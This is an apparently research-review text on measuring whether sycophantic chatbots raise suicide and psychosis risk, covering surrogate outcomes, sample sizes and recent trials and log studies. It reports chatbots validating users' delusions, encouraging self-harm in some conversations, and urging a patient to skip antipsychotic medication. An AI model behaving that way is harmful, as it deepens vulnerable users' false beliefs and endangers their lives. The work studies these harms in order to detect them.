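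### Comparisons in which thoughts, attempts and deaths agree or diverge

Evidence from outside treatment trials is mixed as well. In *Longitudinal Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents*, young people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder had about 4.0 times the odds of suicidal thoughts, 3.3 times the odds of an attempt and 3.9 times the odds of suicide. A researcher who measured only thoughts would have predicted the difference in deaths well. But the figures for thoughts and deaths each came from just two studies, and either odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to more than 7.

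Shi and colleagues note that women report more suicidal thoughts and non-fatal attempts than men, but men are two to four times as likely to die by suicide. Similarly, American adolescents report attempts about three times as often as adults but die by suicide much less often. If one chatbot is popular with teenage girls and another with older men, researchers who compare attempts without adjusting for age and sex could easily misjudge which is more dangerous.

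Differences between men and women show that attempts and deaths can vary independently, for example because some people use more lethal methods, but they do not show how a chatbot would affect either group. In *Surrogate endpoints in suicide research*, Wortzel, Gutierrez and colleagues (2010) argue that surrogates may be especially unreliable in this field, citing psychological tests, brain chemistry, genetics and brain imaging. They recommend that researchers draw conclusions only about the population and behaviour they studied. By that standard, a trial that finds more suicidal thoughts among adult users supports a conclusion only about suicidal thoughts in adults.

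### Finding attempts in medical records

An attempt is harder to identify than a death. Simon and colleagues counted diagnoses of definite or possible self-inflicted injury as attempts, along with poisonings and wounds in patients diagnosed with suicidal thoughts. After clinicians checked 200 full records, the team estimated that 94% of the counted cases were real attempts. The count also missed some attempts, because 11% to 26% of hospital and emergency visits for injury or poisoning had no code for the cause.

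A poor measure of suicide attempts can miss most of them. *Duty to Warn* criticises a study that linked falling antidepressant use to a rise in suicide attempts among young Americans, although suicides did not change. The study counted poisonings by psychiatric drugs, a measure that other researchers said detects only 40% of attempts.

If records miss the same share of attempts in both groups of chatbot users, the rate ratio stays correct, but the study needs more person-years: two and a half times as many if only 40% of attempts are detected. Unequal detection can bias the ratio itself. Suppose sycophancy raises attempts by 50% but also discourages people from seeking help, so that 40% of attempts lead to hospital care instead of 60%. The recorded ratio would be $1.5 \times 40/60 = 1$, hiding the increase. Researchers should therefore ask participants about attempts as well as searching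 records.

### What is lost when only part of an effect carries over

The 191 events needed to detect a ratio of 1.5 accumulate faster when the outcome is more common. The rate of treated attempts below is the one Simon and colleagues found among outpatients who denied suicidal thoughts. The rate of medically serious attempts assumes that one attempt in ten is serious.

| Outcome | Rate per 100,000 a year | Person-years needed |
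|---|---|---|
| Any attempt, by self-report | 900 | 17,000 |
| Attempt in medical records | 250 | 61,000 |
| Medically serious attempt | 90 | 170,000 |
| Suicide | 14 | 1.09 million |

Counting any attempt therefore reduces the required study size to about one sixty-fourth. But it leaves the effect on deaths uncertain, because the additional attempts may be less dangerous than usual. At the rates in the table, roughly 1.5% of suicidal acts are fatal. If sycophancy caused another 450 acts and only 0.5% of those were fatal, attempts would rise by 50% but suicides by only 16%, or about two deaths.

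The next table shows what the ratio for suicide would be if the ratio for attempts were 1.5 and different shares of the effect carried over. The shares are calculated on the logarithm of the ratio.

| Share carried over | Ratio for suicide | Extra suicides per million users a year | Person-years to confirm the effect on suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.50 | 70 | 1.1 million |
| Three-quarters | 1.36 | 50 | 2.1 million |
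| Half | 1.22 | 31 | 4.9 million |
| A quarter | 1.11 | 15 | 21 million |
| None | 1.00 | 0 | Nothing to detect |

A study of 17,000 person-years could not distinguish between these rows. Its estimate would also be imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.13 to 1.99. If researchers thought that between a quarter and all of the effect carried over to suicide, the ratio for suicide could be anywhere from 1.03 to 1.99. Recruiting more users would narrow the confidence interval but would not reduce the uncertainty about how much of the effect carries over.

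Attempts can still be the more efficient outcome to study when a trait affects attempts and suicides differently. Suppose sycophancy raises suicides by 50% but attempts by only 22%, perhaps because it makes attempts more lethal. Detecting the effect on attempts would take about 76,000 person-years, a fourteenth of the number needed for suicides. The study would underestimate the increase in suicides, but it would probably detect a harmful effect. It would miss the harm if sycophancy made attempts more lethal without making them more frequent.

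### Choosing a measure for each purpose

Medically serious attempts are the strongest candidate for the main outcome of a large study. They are closer to suicide than thoughts or plans are, they usually leave a medical record, and they are a severe harm even if the person survives. A study that counted them together with suicides would need about 147,000 person-years to detect a ratio of 1.5, under the same assumption about how many attempts are serious. A large company could collect that much data. A clear increase would justify changing the chatbot without any claim about deaths, but finding no increase would not rule out an increase in suicide.

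Suicidal thoughts are better suited to early warning. A one-year study of 2,900 users is small enough for a company to run before it releases a model widely. The Columbia scale is better than item 9 here because it separates suicidal thoughts from other thoughts of death or self-harm. Distress and hopelessness are most useful for studying how a chatbot harms people, since they may change before suicidal thoughts do. Neither is specific enough to suicide to substitute for it.

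Item 9 can also help researchers recruit people at higher risk. Among outpatients who answer "nearly every day", about 1,750 per 100,000 attempt suicide each year and 95 die by suicide. Detecting a ratio of 1.5 in this group would take about 8,700 person-years for attempts and 160,000 for suicide. Only 2.4% of outpatients give that answer, so a one-year study of attempts would have to screen about 360,000 people, and a study of suicides nearly seven million. Both studies would exclude everyone who denies suicidal thoughts, the group that accounted for most of the suicides among the veterans.

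## Delusional conviction and early symptoms as substitutes for psychosis

The main candidates to replace a diagnosed psychotic episode are milder forms of the same symptoms, such as suspicious ideas, odd beliefs and occasionally hearing a voice. These symptoms are far more common than psychosis, and most people who have them never develop a psychotic disorder.

### From passing odd beliefs to a first episode

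Psychotic-like experiences are brief or mild versions of delusions and hallucinations in people who are not ill. Someone may hear their name called in an empty house, or feel for an afternoon that strangers are talking about them. The clinical high-risk state is more serious, and identifying it takes a trained interviewer. Most people in this state have symptoms too mild to count as psychosis but which have lasted for more than a year on average. Others have had full psychotic symptoms for a very short time, or have a genetic risk and are coping less well than before.

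| Stage | How common | Share who develop psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic-like experiences | About 8% at age 24 | 0.5% to 1% a year |
| Clinical high-risk state | 1.7% of young people, 19.2% of young patients | 9% within 6 months, 15% within 1 year, 19% within 2 years, 25% within 3 years |
| First psychotic episode | 27 new cases per 100,000 person-years | |

The frequencies of the high-risk state come from *Prevalence of Individuals at Clinical High-Risk of Psychosis in the General Population* (Salazar de Pablo, Woods and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 35 studies and also cites the figures for psychotic-like experiences. The shares of high-risk people who develop psychosis come from *Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* (Salazar De Pablo, Radua and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis of 130 studies with 9,222 people. This step, which researchers call transition,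 becomes less frequent with time, and *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* cites an estimate of 35% after ten years.

Estimates for the milder experiences depend on how researchers ask. *Unravelling Distress in Psychotic‐Like Experiences* gives about 8% for the general population but up to a quarter for adolescents. *Prevalence and Predictors of Interview-Assessed Clinical High-Risk Symptoms in the General Population* (Schultze-Lutter and Michel, 2018) reports interviews with 2,683 people aged 16 to 40, of whom 13.8% had current risk symptoms. Only 2.4% of those interviewed met any criterion for high risk, mostly because the symptoms were infrequent.

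Most people who have psychotic experiences have them only a few times, which also helps explain why so few develop a psychotic disorder. *Health Conditions and Psychotic Experiences* cites a study of 31,261 adults in 18 countries. Among those who had ever had a psychotic experience, 32% had only one and another 32% had two to five. *Conceptualizing a less paranoid schizophrenia* cites estimates that 80% of such experiences pass and that 7% of people who have them go on to a psychotic disorder. Children and adolescents who report them are nearly four times as likely as others to develop one, according to *The Translational Future of Stress Neurobiology and Psychosis Vulnerability*. Their risk is still low, because the risk for others is very low.

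The transition rates for the high-risk state probably do not apply to everyone who meets its criteria. If 1.7% of young people were at high risk and 15% of them became psychotic within a year, there would be 255 new cases per 100,000. The treated incidence at ages 18 to 24 is only about 44 per 100,000, averaged over men and women. Some cases never reach treatment, but a likelier reason for most of the gap is that researchers measured transition mainly in people who had sought help. If a chatbot company screened its users for high-risk symptoms, far fewer than 15% of those who met the criteria would probably become psychotic within a year.

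### Measuring conviction, preoccupation, distress and sleep

An odd belief alone is weak evidence of illness. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) cites research in which clinically significant delusions differed from ordinary odd beliefs mainly in conviction (how sure the person is), preoccupation (how much they think about the belief) and distress. The Peters Delusions Inventory measures all three. People report which of 21 unusual ideas they have had, then rate each of those for distress, preoccupation and conviction. For patients with established delusions, clinicians can rate the same features in an interview, using the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales.

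Psychologists designed most screening questionnaires to find people at risk rather than to follow them from day to day. The Prodromal Questionnaire, Brief Version (PQ-B) covers 21 experiences in the past month and how distressing they were, so someone who fills it in after a week with a new chatbot is mostly describing the weeks before they started using it.

In a short study, researchers need to ask about the same belief often. Every evening, they could ask the man in the earlier example how sure he is, from 0 to 100, that his colleagues are monitoring him, how many hours he spent thinking about it and how much it upset him. All three answers can change from one day to the next, as can his sleep, which he could record in a morning diary or with a wrist motion sensor. Whether he meets the criteria for the high-risk state would change much more slowly.

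Sleep may change first, but the change is hard to interpret. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of the 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. Her symptoms appeared after she had spent about two nights awake talking to GPT-4o. The sleeplessness could have caused the delusion or been its first sign.

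Ratings from 0 to 100 need few participants. If they have a standard deviation of 25 points and sycophancy raises conviction by 5 points, the number of people per group is:

$$n = 2 \times 7.85 \times \left(\frac{25}{5}\right)^2 \approx 393$$

This assumes that every participant has a belief to rate. If only 8% of users do, and the effect is limited to them, the average for all users rises by 0.4 points. Researchers would do better to recruit people who already hold an unusual belief and have them rate it again some weeks later, since a rise that fades within days may be unrelated to psychosis.

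### Whether reducing early symptoms prevents psychosis

Delusional conviction has an advantage over suicidal thoughts as a substitute for a severe outcome, because conviction is part of psychosis itself. Having a delusion means believing it, whereas a person can die by suicide without having reported suicidal thoughts. Transition to psychosis is a threshold on a scale of severity, and *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* calls that threshold arbitrary but clinically meaningful. In one study the paper cites, 27 of 33 people who crossed the threshold still met the criteria for psychosis a year later.

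This closeness does not make conviction a surrogate endpoint, because the same average rise in conviction can lead to different numbers of new cases. A chatbot that raised conviction by 5 points would cause no new cases among people far below the threshold, but could cause many among people just below it.

Randomised trials could show whether a treatment's effect on early symptoms predicts its effect on psychosis, but the available trials are small. *Transition to psychosis in randomized clinical trials* pooled 15 trials that reported transition after one year, with 869 high-risk participants in total. The risk was 14.0%, so there were about 122 transitions, or eight per trial. Suppose the treatments' true effects ranged from halving the risk of transition to doubling it, and their effects on symptoms predicted these effects perfectly. With eight transitions per trial, the measured $R^2$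 would typically be only about 0.2.

The same meta-analysis found nearly equal transition risks after one year in trials (14.0%) and observational cohorts (13.8%). This comparison does not separate treated from untreated people, so it is not evidence that the treatments failed.

Antipsychotic drugs reduce psychotic symptoms, so they seem to offer a way to test whether treating early symptoms prevents psychosis. *The temporal dynamics of transition to psychosis in individuals at clinical high-risk* (Raballo, Poletti and Preti, 2023) reports that high-risk people who were already taking these drugs at the start of a study were more likely to become psychotic. Doctors probably prescribed the drugs to those who were most ill, as with antidepressants and suicide. The finding therefore cannot show that the drugs cause psychosis, or that treating early symptoms fails to prevent it. Whether treatment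 prevents psychosis matters for chatbots, but neither meta-analysis can settle it.

Researchers may not need a substitute for psychosis when they study high-risk patients. Suppose that switching these patients to a less sycophantic chatbot cut their one-year risk of psychosis from 15% to 10%. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial would need 191 cases of psychosis, or about 1,500 participants followed for a year. To find that many participants, researchers would have to assess roughly 8,000 young patients or 90,000 young people from the general population. Participants recruited from the general population would also develop psychosis less often, so that trial would have to be larger still. Either trial would miss many people at risk. In their 2021 meta-analysis, Salazar de Pablo and colleagues cite evidence that most young people at risk go undetected until they are psychotic.

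### A survey of young adults

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 through the online platform Prolific in July 2025. Of the 952 people they analysed, 846 had used generative AI. They split these users at a PQ-B distress score of 20, with 241 at or above it and 605 below.

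| | High PQ-B score | Low PQ-B score |
|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| See AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| AI communicates things that only they can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| Have discovered secret truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
| AI is an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |

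High scorers were more likely to agree with all 16 delusion-related statements in the survey, although they were no more likely to have tried AI. This is good evidence that people with more psychotic-like symptoms bring them into their conversations with chatbots, or at least into how they think about chatbots.

It is much weaker evidence that chatbots cause the symptoms. Everyone answered once, so the symptoms may have come before the heavy use. The questions also partly overlap, because a person who suspects others of plotting will tend to agree with a statement about plots that mentions AI. The last statement in the table could be a political opinion. The high scorers are not a high-risk group in the clinical sense. They made up 28% of the sample, so if 1.7% of young people are at high risk, at most about 6% of the high scorers were.

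Buck and Maheux compared people with different symptoms rather than users of different chatbots. To study sycophancy, they would need to record which model each person used and repeat the questionnaire over several months.

### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, and these are in time order at least within each of the 4,761 conversations. The team's AI model labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional. It labelled 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or implying feelings or consciousness, and 37.5% as attributing great significance to the user or the user's ideas. Common themes were sentient AI and pseudoscientific discoveries such as faster-than-light travel.

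When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romance may keep people talking, or people who talk for longer may become more intimate. Some replies were dangerous whatever their cause. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

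The team left out logs without signs of delusions and had no comparison group, so the study cannot show whether people who stayed well received fewer grandiose replies. It also has no diagnoses, so nobody can tell which participants had a psychotic episode.

Mehta and colleagues used logs from 19 people, collected by largely the same team, to ask who was influencing whom. They modelled the probability $p$ that a user's next message would endorse a delusion:

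$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{chatbot}}\,z_{\text{chatbot}} + \beta_{\text{user}}\,z_{\text{user}}$$

Each $z$ is a sum over one side's earlier delusional messages, with each message counting less after every turn, and each $\beta$ is the strength of that side's influence. A similar equation describes the chatbot's messages. When the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs significantly worse. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages raised the odds of another delusional message from the user by nearly half, about as much as the user's own earlier messages did.

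The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence, roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion again. If this is right, two chatbots that are equally agreeable in a single reply could differ greatly in how long they sustain a delusion.

As Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, the order of messages alone does not establish cause. A sleepless night or a new topic could make both the user's and the chatbot's messages more delusional, and the user may have been ill before the first message. The labels also describe what people wrote, which may not match how strongly they believed it. A user may write all evening about the chatbot being conscious while half doubting it, and another may stop writing about a belief because they have become certain of it.

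### A simulation of delusional language

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built simulated users from Reddit posts. One group came from 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences, and the other from people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. The researchers gave a language model five of a person's posts and had it imitate that person in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5 and two smaller models. A classifier then scored each message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language.

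With GPT-5, the first group's score averaged 0.75 and rose by 0.021 per turn. The other group's score averaged 0.37 and fell by 0.013 per turn. The researchers then repeated the first group's conversations but told the chatbot the user's current score before each reply. This time the score fell by 0.019 per turn. This is the only one of these studies that changed a chatbot's behaviour and observed the result, which is the kind of comparison needed to study sycophancy.

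But no people took part. A language model that imitates a worried user may drift towards whatever its partner writes in ways a real user would not. The exact slopes also deserve caution, because a steady rise of 0.021 per turn around an average of 0.75 would end above the maximum score of 1.

The score may not measure delusions well either. The classifier learned to distinguish posts in the two sets of forums, and the first set included forums on daydreaming and derealisation, a feeling that the world is unreal. People with derealisation usually know that the feeling is false. Shimgekar and colleagues warn that a lower score is not evidence of weaker delusional belief. Their simulation is useful for choosing which chatbot variants to test on people, but it cannot show how many cases of psychosis a variant would cause or prevent.

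### Worsening and new onset

A chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone who has never had it, or worsen an existing illness. At Vanderbilt, raters judged that a chatbot had caused new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three of 28 cases, so worsening may be more common.

It can also happen in a different way. Abesadze and colleagues describe a 19-year-old man in his first episode who spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. The chatbot validated his delusions and his fear of medication, and encouraged him not to take his antipsychotic. He improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection, taught him about his illness and helped him rebuild contact with other people. A study that measured only conviction could have missed the untaken tablets. (The review's 35 "cases" are publications, some of them opinion articles, so they do not show how often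 any of this happens.)

Relapse and first-episode psychosis have very different base rates. If 1% of 100,000 users have an established psychotic illness and 20% of those relapse each year, there would be 200 relapses a year, compared with 27 first episodes. If sycophancy doubled the number of first episodes but had no effect on relapse, the combined count would rise from 227 to 254, a ratio of only 1.12. Detecting that increase would take about a million person-years, while a study of first episodes alone would need 163,000.

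Researchers should therefore study new onset and worsening separately. To study new onset, they need to recruit people with no earlier psychosis, use a first diagnosis in health records as the outcome, and follow participants for at least another year because diagnosis is often late. Ratings of delusional conviction are of limited use here because most participants have no delusion to rate. To study worsening, they can recruit patients with psychosis, count relapses, hospital admissions and missed medication, and rate conviction and distress weekly. If 20% of patients relapse in a year, about 760 would be enough to detect a ratio of 1.5.

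Some people will not fit either group. Abesadze and colleagues also describe a 41-year-old man who became paranoid after working long hours with AI tools and sleeping very little. He had previously had a drug-induced psychosis, so his illness could count as either a relapse or a new illness. A study should classify such cases using a rule written in advance, and the person applying it should not know which chatbot was used.

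## What chatbot experiments have measured instead of severe outcomes

At least three randomised trials have assigned people to different chatbots, followed them for several weeks, and measured outcomes such as loneliness, mood and attachment. None could have studied suicide or psychosis directly, because together they covered about 310 person-years, in which we would expect 0.04 suicides and 0.08 first psychotic episodes.

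*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) varied how sycophantic a chatbot was. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from MIT and OpenAI, compared text and voice versions of ChatGPT. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example through humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience.

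| Trial | Participants | What differed between groups | Use of the chatbot | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,400 US adults | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | 84% with AI, 90% without |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 US adults | Text or one of two voices; type of topic | About 5 minutes a day for 4 weeks | 39% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | Five levels of relationship-seeking; type of topic; memory | 5 to 10 minutes each weekday for 4 weeks | 89% |

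### Effects on relationships, loneliness and mood

Ibrahim and colleagues built all three chatbots from the same version of GPT-4o. They instructed the sycophantic one to agree with and support the user's views. They removed any validating language from the neutral one's replies in a second step. They gave the challenging one a hidden example in which a user asks it to point out flaws in their reasoning. Participants discussed situations in which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

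After three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The sycophantic chatbot also narrowed the gap between people's willingness to seek advice from AI and from friends and family (by 0.19 standard deviations). It had no significant effect on time spent with others or on feeling understood by them, and emotional well-being did not differ between the three chatbots.

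The measure closest to delusional conviction was how certain participants felt about their own view of a situation. They felt more certain with the sycophantic chatbot than with the challenging one, but not significantly more than with the neutral one. Their certainty did not grow over the three weeks, but the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, which may have made escalation less likely.

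People who used the sycophantic chatbot also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. These intentions may matter more than mood, because people follow chatbots' advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which participants reported following advice about health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. It also cites evidence that people rarely adopt moral advice if the chatbot justifies it badly.

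Fang and colleagues' trial provides less evidence about sycophancy. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the planned outcomes as loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. People who used a voice version ended the trial 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4, a difference of only about 0.05 standard deviations. The analysis also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which depended on the version, so random assignment does not fully protect the comparison from bias.

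In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This suggests reverse causation. Loneliness fell slightly across Fang and colleagues' whole trial, but without a group that used no AI, they could not tell whether ChatGPT was responsible.

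Kirk and colleagues made their chatbot more or less relationship-seeking by directly adjusting the model's internal activity. The relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. They had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined score from questionnaires about depression, anxiety and well-being (difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

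People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot, and the most extreme version put them off. If sycophancy works the same way, a trial that compares only a very sycophantic chatbot with a very blunt one could miss the most harmful level of sycophancy.

### Who took part

Fang and colleagues required participants to be over 18 and fluent in English. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or finished implausibly fast. Neither trial listed mental illness or suicide risk among its criteria, so both probably included some people at risk. If serious suicidal thoughts in the past year were as common among Ibrahim and colleagues' participants as among US adults generally (5.3%), each of the four groups would have included about 18 people who had had them. With 18 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about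 0.9 standard deviations or more.

Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample that resembled the UK population and monitored participants' welfare. They acknowledge that chatbots may harm vulnerable users in ways that a study of the general population does not reveal.

People who deteriorated may also be missing from the results. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row or returned a survey more than 72 hours late. Someone in a crisis could easily do either. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their groups, but people in each group could still have left for different reasons.

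None of the trials tested the kind of use described in the reported cases. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged two and a half hours with ChatGPT over four weeks, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day. The 26-year-old woman who believed she could reach her dead brother had stayed awake for about two nights using a chatbot.

### How large a trial needs to be

The earlier formula for ratings of conviction applies to any outcome measured on a scale. Detecting a standardised difference of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 requires about 1,570. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 per group, which gives only 26% power to detect a difference of 0.1. If the true difference were 0.1, the estimates that reached significance would average about 0.2, which is close to the two effects they reported. The true effects could therefore be about half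 as large as reported.

Researchers need fewer participants if they adjust for each person's starting score. If starting and final scores have a correlation of $r$, the adjustment multiplies the required number by $1-r^2$. With a correlation of 0.7, about 800 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.1. Kirk and colleagues made this adjustment, which helps explain their narrow confidence interval.

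Dropout increases the number of people a study must enrol. To finish with 1,570 people per group, researchers would have to enrol about 1,860 in each if they lost participants at the same rate as the chatbot groups in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, and about 4,060 if they kept the same share of participants as Fang and colleagues.

### From a small average shift to the extremes

Even a difference as small as 0.1 standard deviations could matter at the extremes. Suppose distress follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and one person in 1,000 is above some dangerous threshold, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the average. If everyone's distress rises by 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold is 2.99 standard deviations above the new average, and 1.39 people in 1,000 are above it, about 40% more than before.

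The proportional increase is larger for rarer outcomes. If only 14 people in 100,000 exceed a threshold, the same shift would increase that number by 47%. This calculation does not establish that a trial of about 3,100 people can replace a suicide study with a million person-years.

That conclusion depends on everyone moving by the same amount. The table shows how many people would be above the 1-in-1,000 threshold if some moved more than others.

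| Change in distress, in standard deviations | Average change | People above the threshold, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Everyone rises by 0.1 | 0.1 | 139 |
| The less distressed half rise by 0.2, and the others do not change | 0.1 | 100 |
| A random 10% rise by 1, and the others do not change | 0.1 | 273 |
| A random 10% rise by 1, and the others fall by 0.11 | 0 | 245 |

The same average change can therefore leave the number of people in danger unchanged or nearly triple it. In the last row, the chatbot slightly helps 90% of its users but more than doubles the number in danger, and a trial would show no average effect.

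Chatbots could plausibly affect some users much more than others, because clinicians worry about a minority who deteriorate badly. If 1% of users got worse by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would worsen by only 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting that change would take about 39,000 people per group.

Researchers can look for unequal effects by comparing the spread of scores as well as the average. In the fourth row of the table, the standard deviation rises by about 4%, but a trial with 1,570 people per group would have only about 40% power to detect that increase. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether sycophancy had larger effects on people with fewer social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI, and found no such pattern. This is only mildly reassuring, because their trial was small for such comparisons and none of these traits is a psychiatric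 diagnosis.

Even if everyone responded equally, Kirk and colleagues' precise null result would not rule out an important effect. A shift of −0.05 would reduce the number of people above the 1-in-1,000 threshold by 16%, and a shift of 0.05 would increase it by 18%.

The bell curve is also an assumption. Among 1,570 people, only one or two would be above the threshold, so a trial of this size provides almost no information about the curve's shape there. Short questionnaires have a maximum score, and someone who has reached it cannot score higher when they get worse. Suicide also does not simply correspond to the highest scores on a distress scale, since veterans with severe depressive symptoms died by suicide at almost the same rate as those with moderate symptoms.

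### Severe disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations

Companies can observe far more people by analysing conversations directly. Sharma and colleagues used a Claude model to rate 1.5 million conversations that users had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This is the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The model rated each type from none to severe. Confirming a user's belief in a government plot against them would count as severe reality distortion.

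According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The figures were one in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation.

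Like OpenAI's weekly estimates, these rates are sensitive to small rating errors. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but a one-level error is enough to count a moderate conversation as severe. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe, so if the model wrongly rated 10% of truly moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about half of the severe total.

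The rates are also per conversation, not per person, so the share of users affected again depends on how often the same people have affected conversations. If everyone had 150 conversations a month, severe reality distortion could affect from about 0.08% to 11% of users in that month.

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, but below average when they appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

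User satisfaction is a poor safety measure for delusions because a person convinced of a false belief has no reason to complain. This measure also favours sycophancy more generally. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

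### How disclosure distorts a record of distress

A chatbot can change how much distress users express without changing how much they feel. If it encourages more of them to talk about their distress, distress will seem more common in their chats, just as greater openness can raise scores on a distress questionnaire.

Counting users who mention distress can also understate harm. A man who fears that his colleagues are monitoring him may first write "am I going crazy?" and describe his anxiety. If the chatbot assures him that he is right, he may stop asking and sound calmer while his conviction grows. Suppose 10% of a less sycophantic chatbot's users are seriously distressed and 30% of them mention it. Suppose also that 12% of a more sycophantic chatbot's users are seriously distressed but, because they feel validated, only 25% mention it. The recorded share would be 3.0% for both chatbots.

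The trials provide some evidence for both kinds of error. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots made people about 2.5 points more comfortable sharing personal information, on a 100-point scale. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people disclosed more about themselves in text than by voice. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of vulnerability became more common in the conversations that users had rated, but could not rule out that people had become more willing to disclose vulnerability.

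Relationship-seeking chatbots made Kirk and colleagues' participants feel slightly better right after a conversation but did not improve their mental health after a month. A questionnaire given at the end of a chat may therefore mostly measure the chat's immediate effect on mood.

Researchers can reduce both errors by asking everyone the same questions outside the chatbot at fixed times, such as every Sunday evening. They can also estimate how often users disclose distress by checking how many who report it on the questionnaire had mentioned it to their chatbot. Sleep sensors and reports from relatives would help too, because they depend less on what the user chooses to say.

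### Tracking escalation instead of a single score

Morrin and colleagues argue that safety tests focus too much on a chatbot's final reply. They propose measuring how a whole conversation develops, including when the chatbot first confirms a delusion, how often it does so again, and whether it keeps offering help. Researchers could count the turns before the first warning sign and compare that number between chatbot versions, much as medical trials compare the time until a relapse.

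Morrin and colleagues cite an OpenAI test with conversations of up to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies about suicide and self-harm as conversations became longer, while the October version was more stable. A test with a single question could have missed that difference. Most tests are much shorter than OpenAI's, so the researchers recommend checking them against long, realistic conversations.

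They also say that researchers cannot reliably infer someone's mental state from a transcript. A calm person and an agitated one may write similar messages, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Researchers should therefore pair transcripts with measurements of the people themselves. After each conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they are of their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and then record how they sleep that night.

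Tracking escalation across sessions can require fewer participants than comparing a single score. Suppose participants rate their conviction from 0 to 100 in each of 12 sessions. Their usual levels have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each person's answers vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 15. If sycophancy gradually adds 5 points by the last session, researchers who compare only final scores need 393 people per group. If they fit a straight line to each person's 12 scores and compare the slopes, they need about 120 per group, because a person's usual level doesn't affect their slope. They need about 200 if conviction also drifts at different rates for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1 point per session.

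Slopes also remove one form of disclosure bias. If a chatbot makes users more open by the same amount in every session, their scores are higher throughout but do not rise faster. But openness can also grow over time, which would bias the slope. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to emotional topics were 4 points more comfortable with disclosure than people assigned to political ones in the first week, and 9 points more comfortable in the fourth. A transcript could likewise show escalating distress when the user was only becoming more candid.

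The evidence that escalation matters is limited. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion usually intensified during the conversations they examined in detail. But they had selected conversations rated moderate or severe, and conversations that escalate are more likely to be rated that way. They also could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

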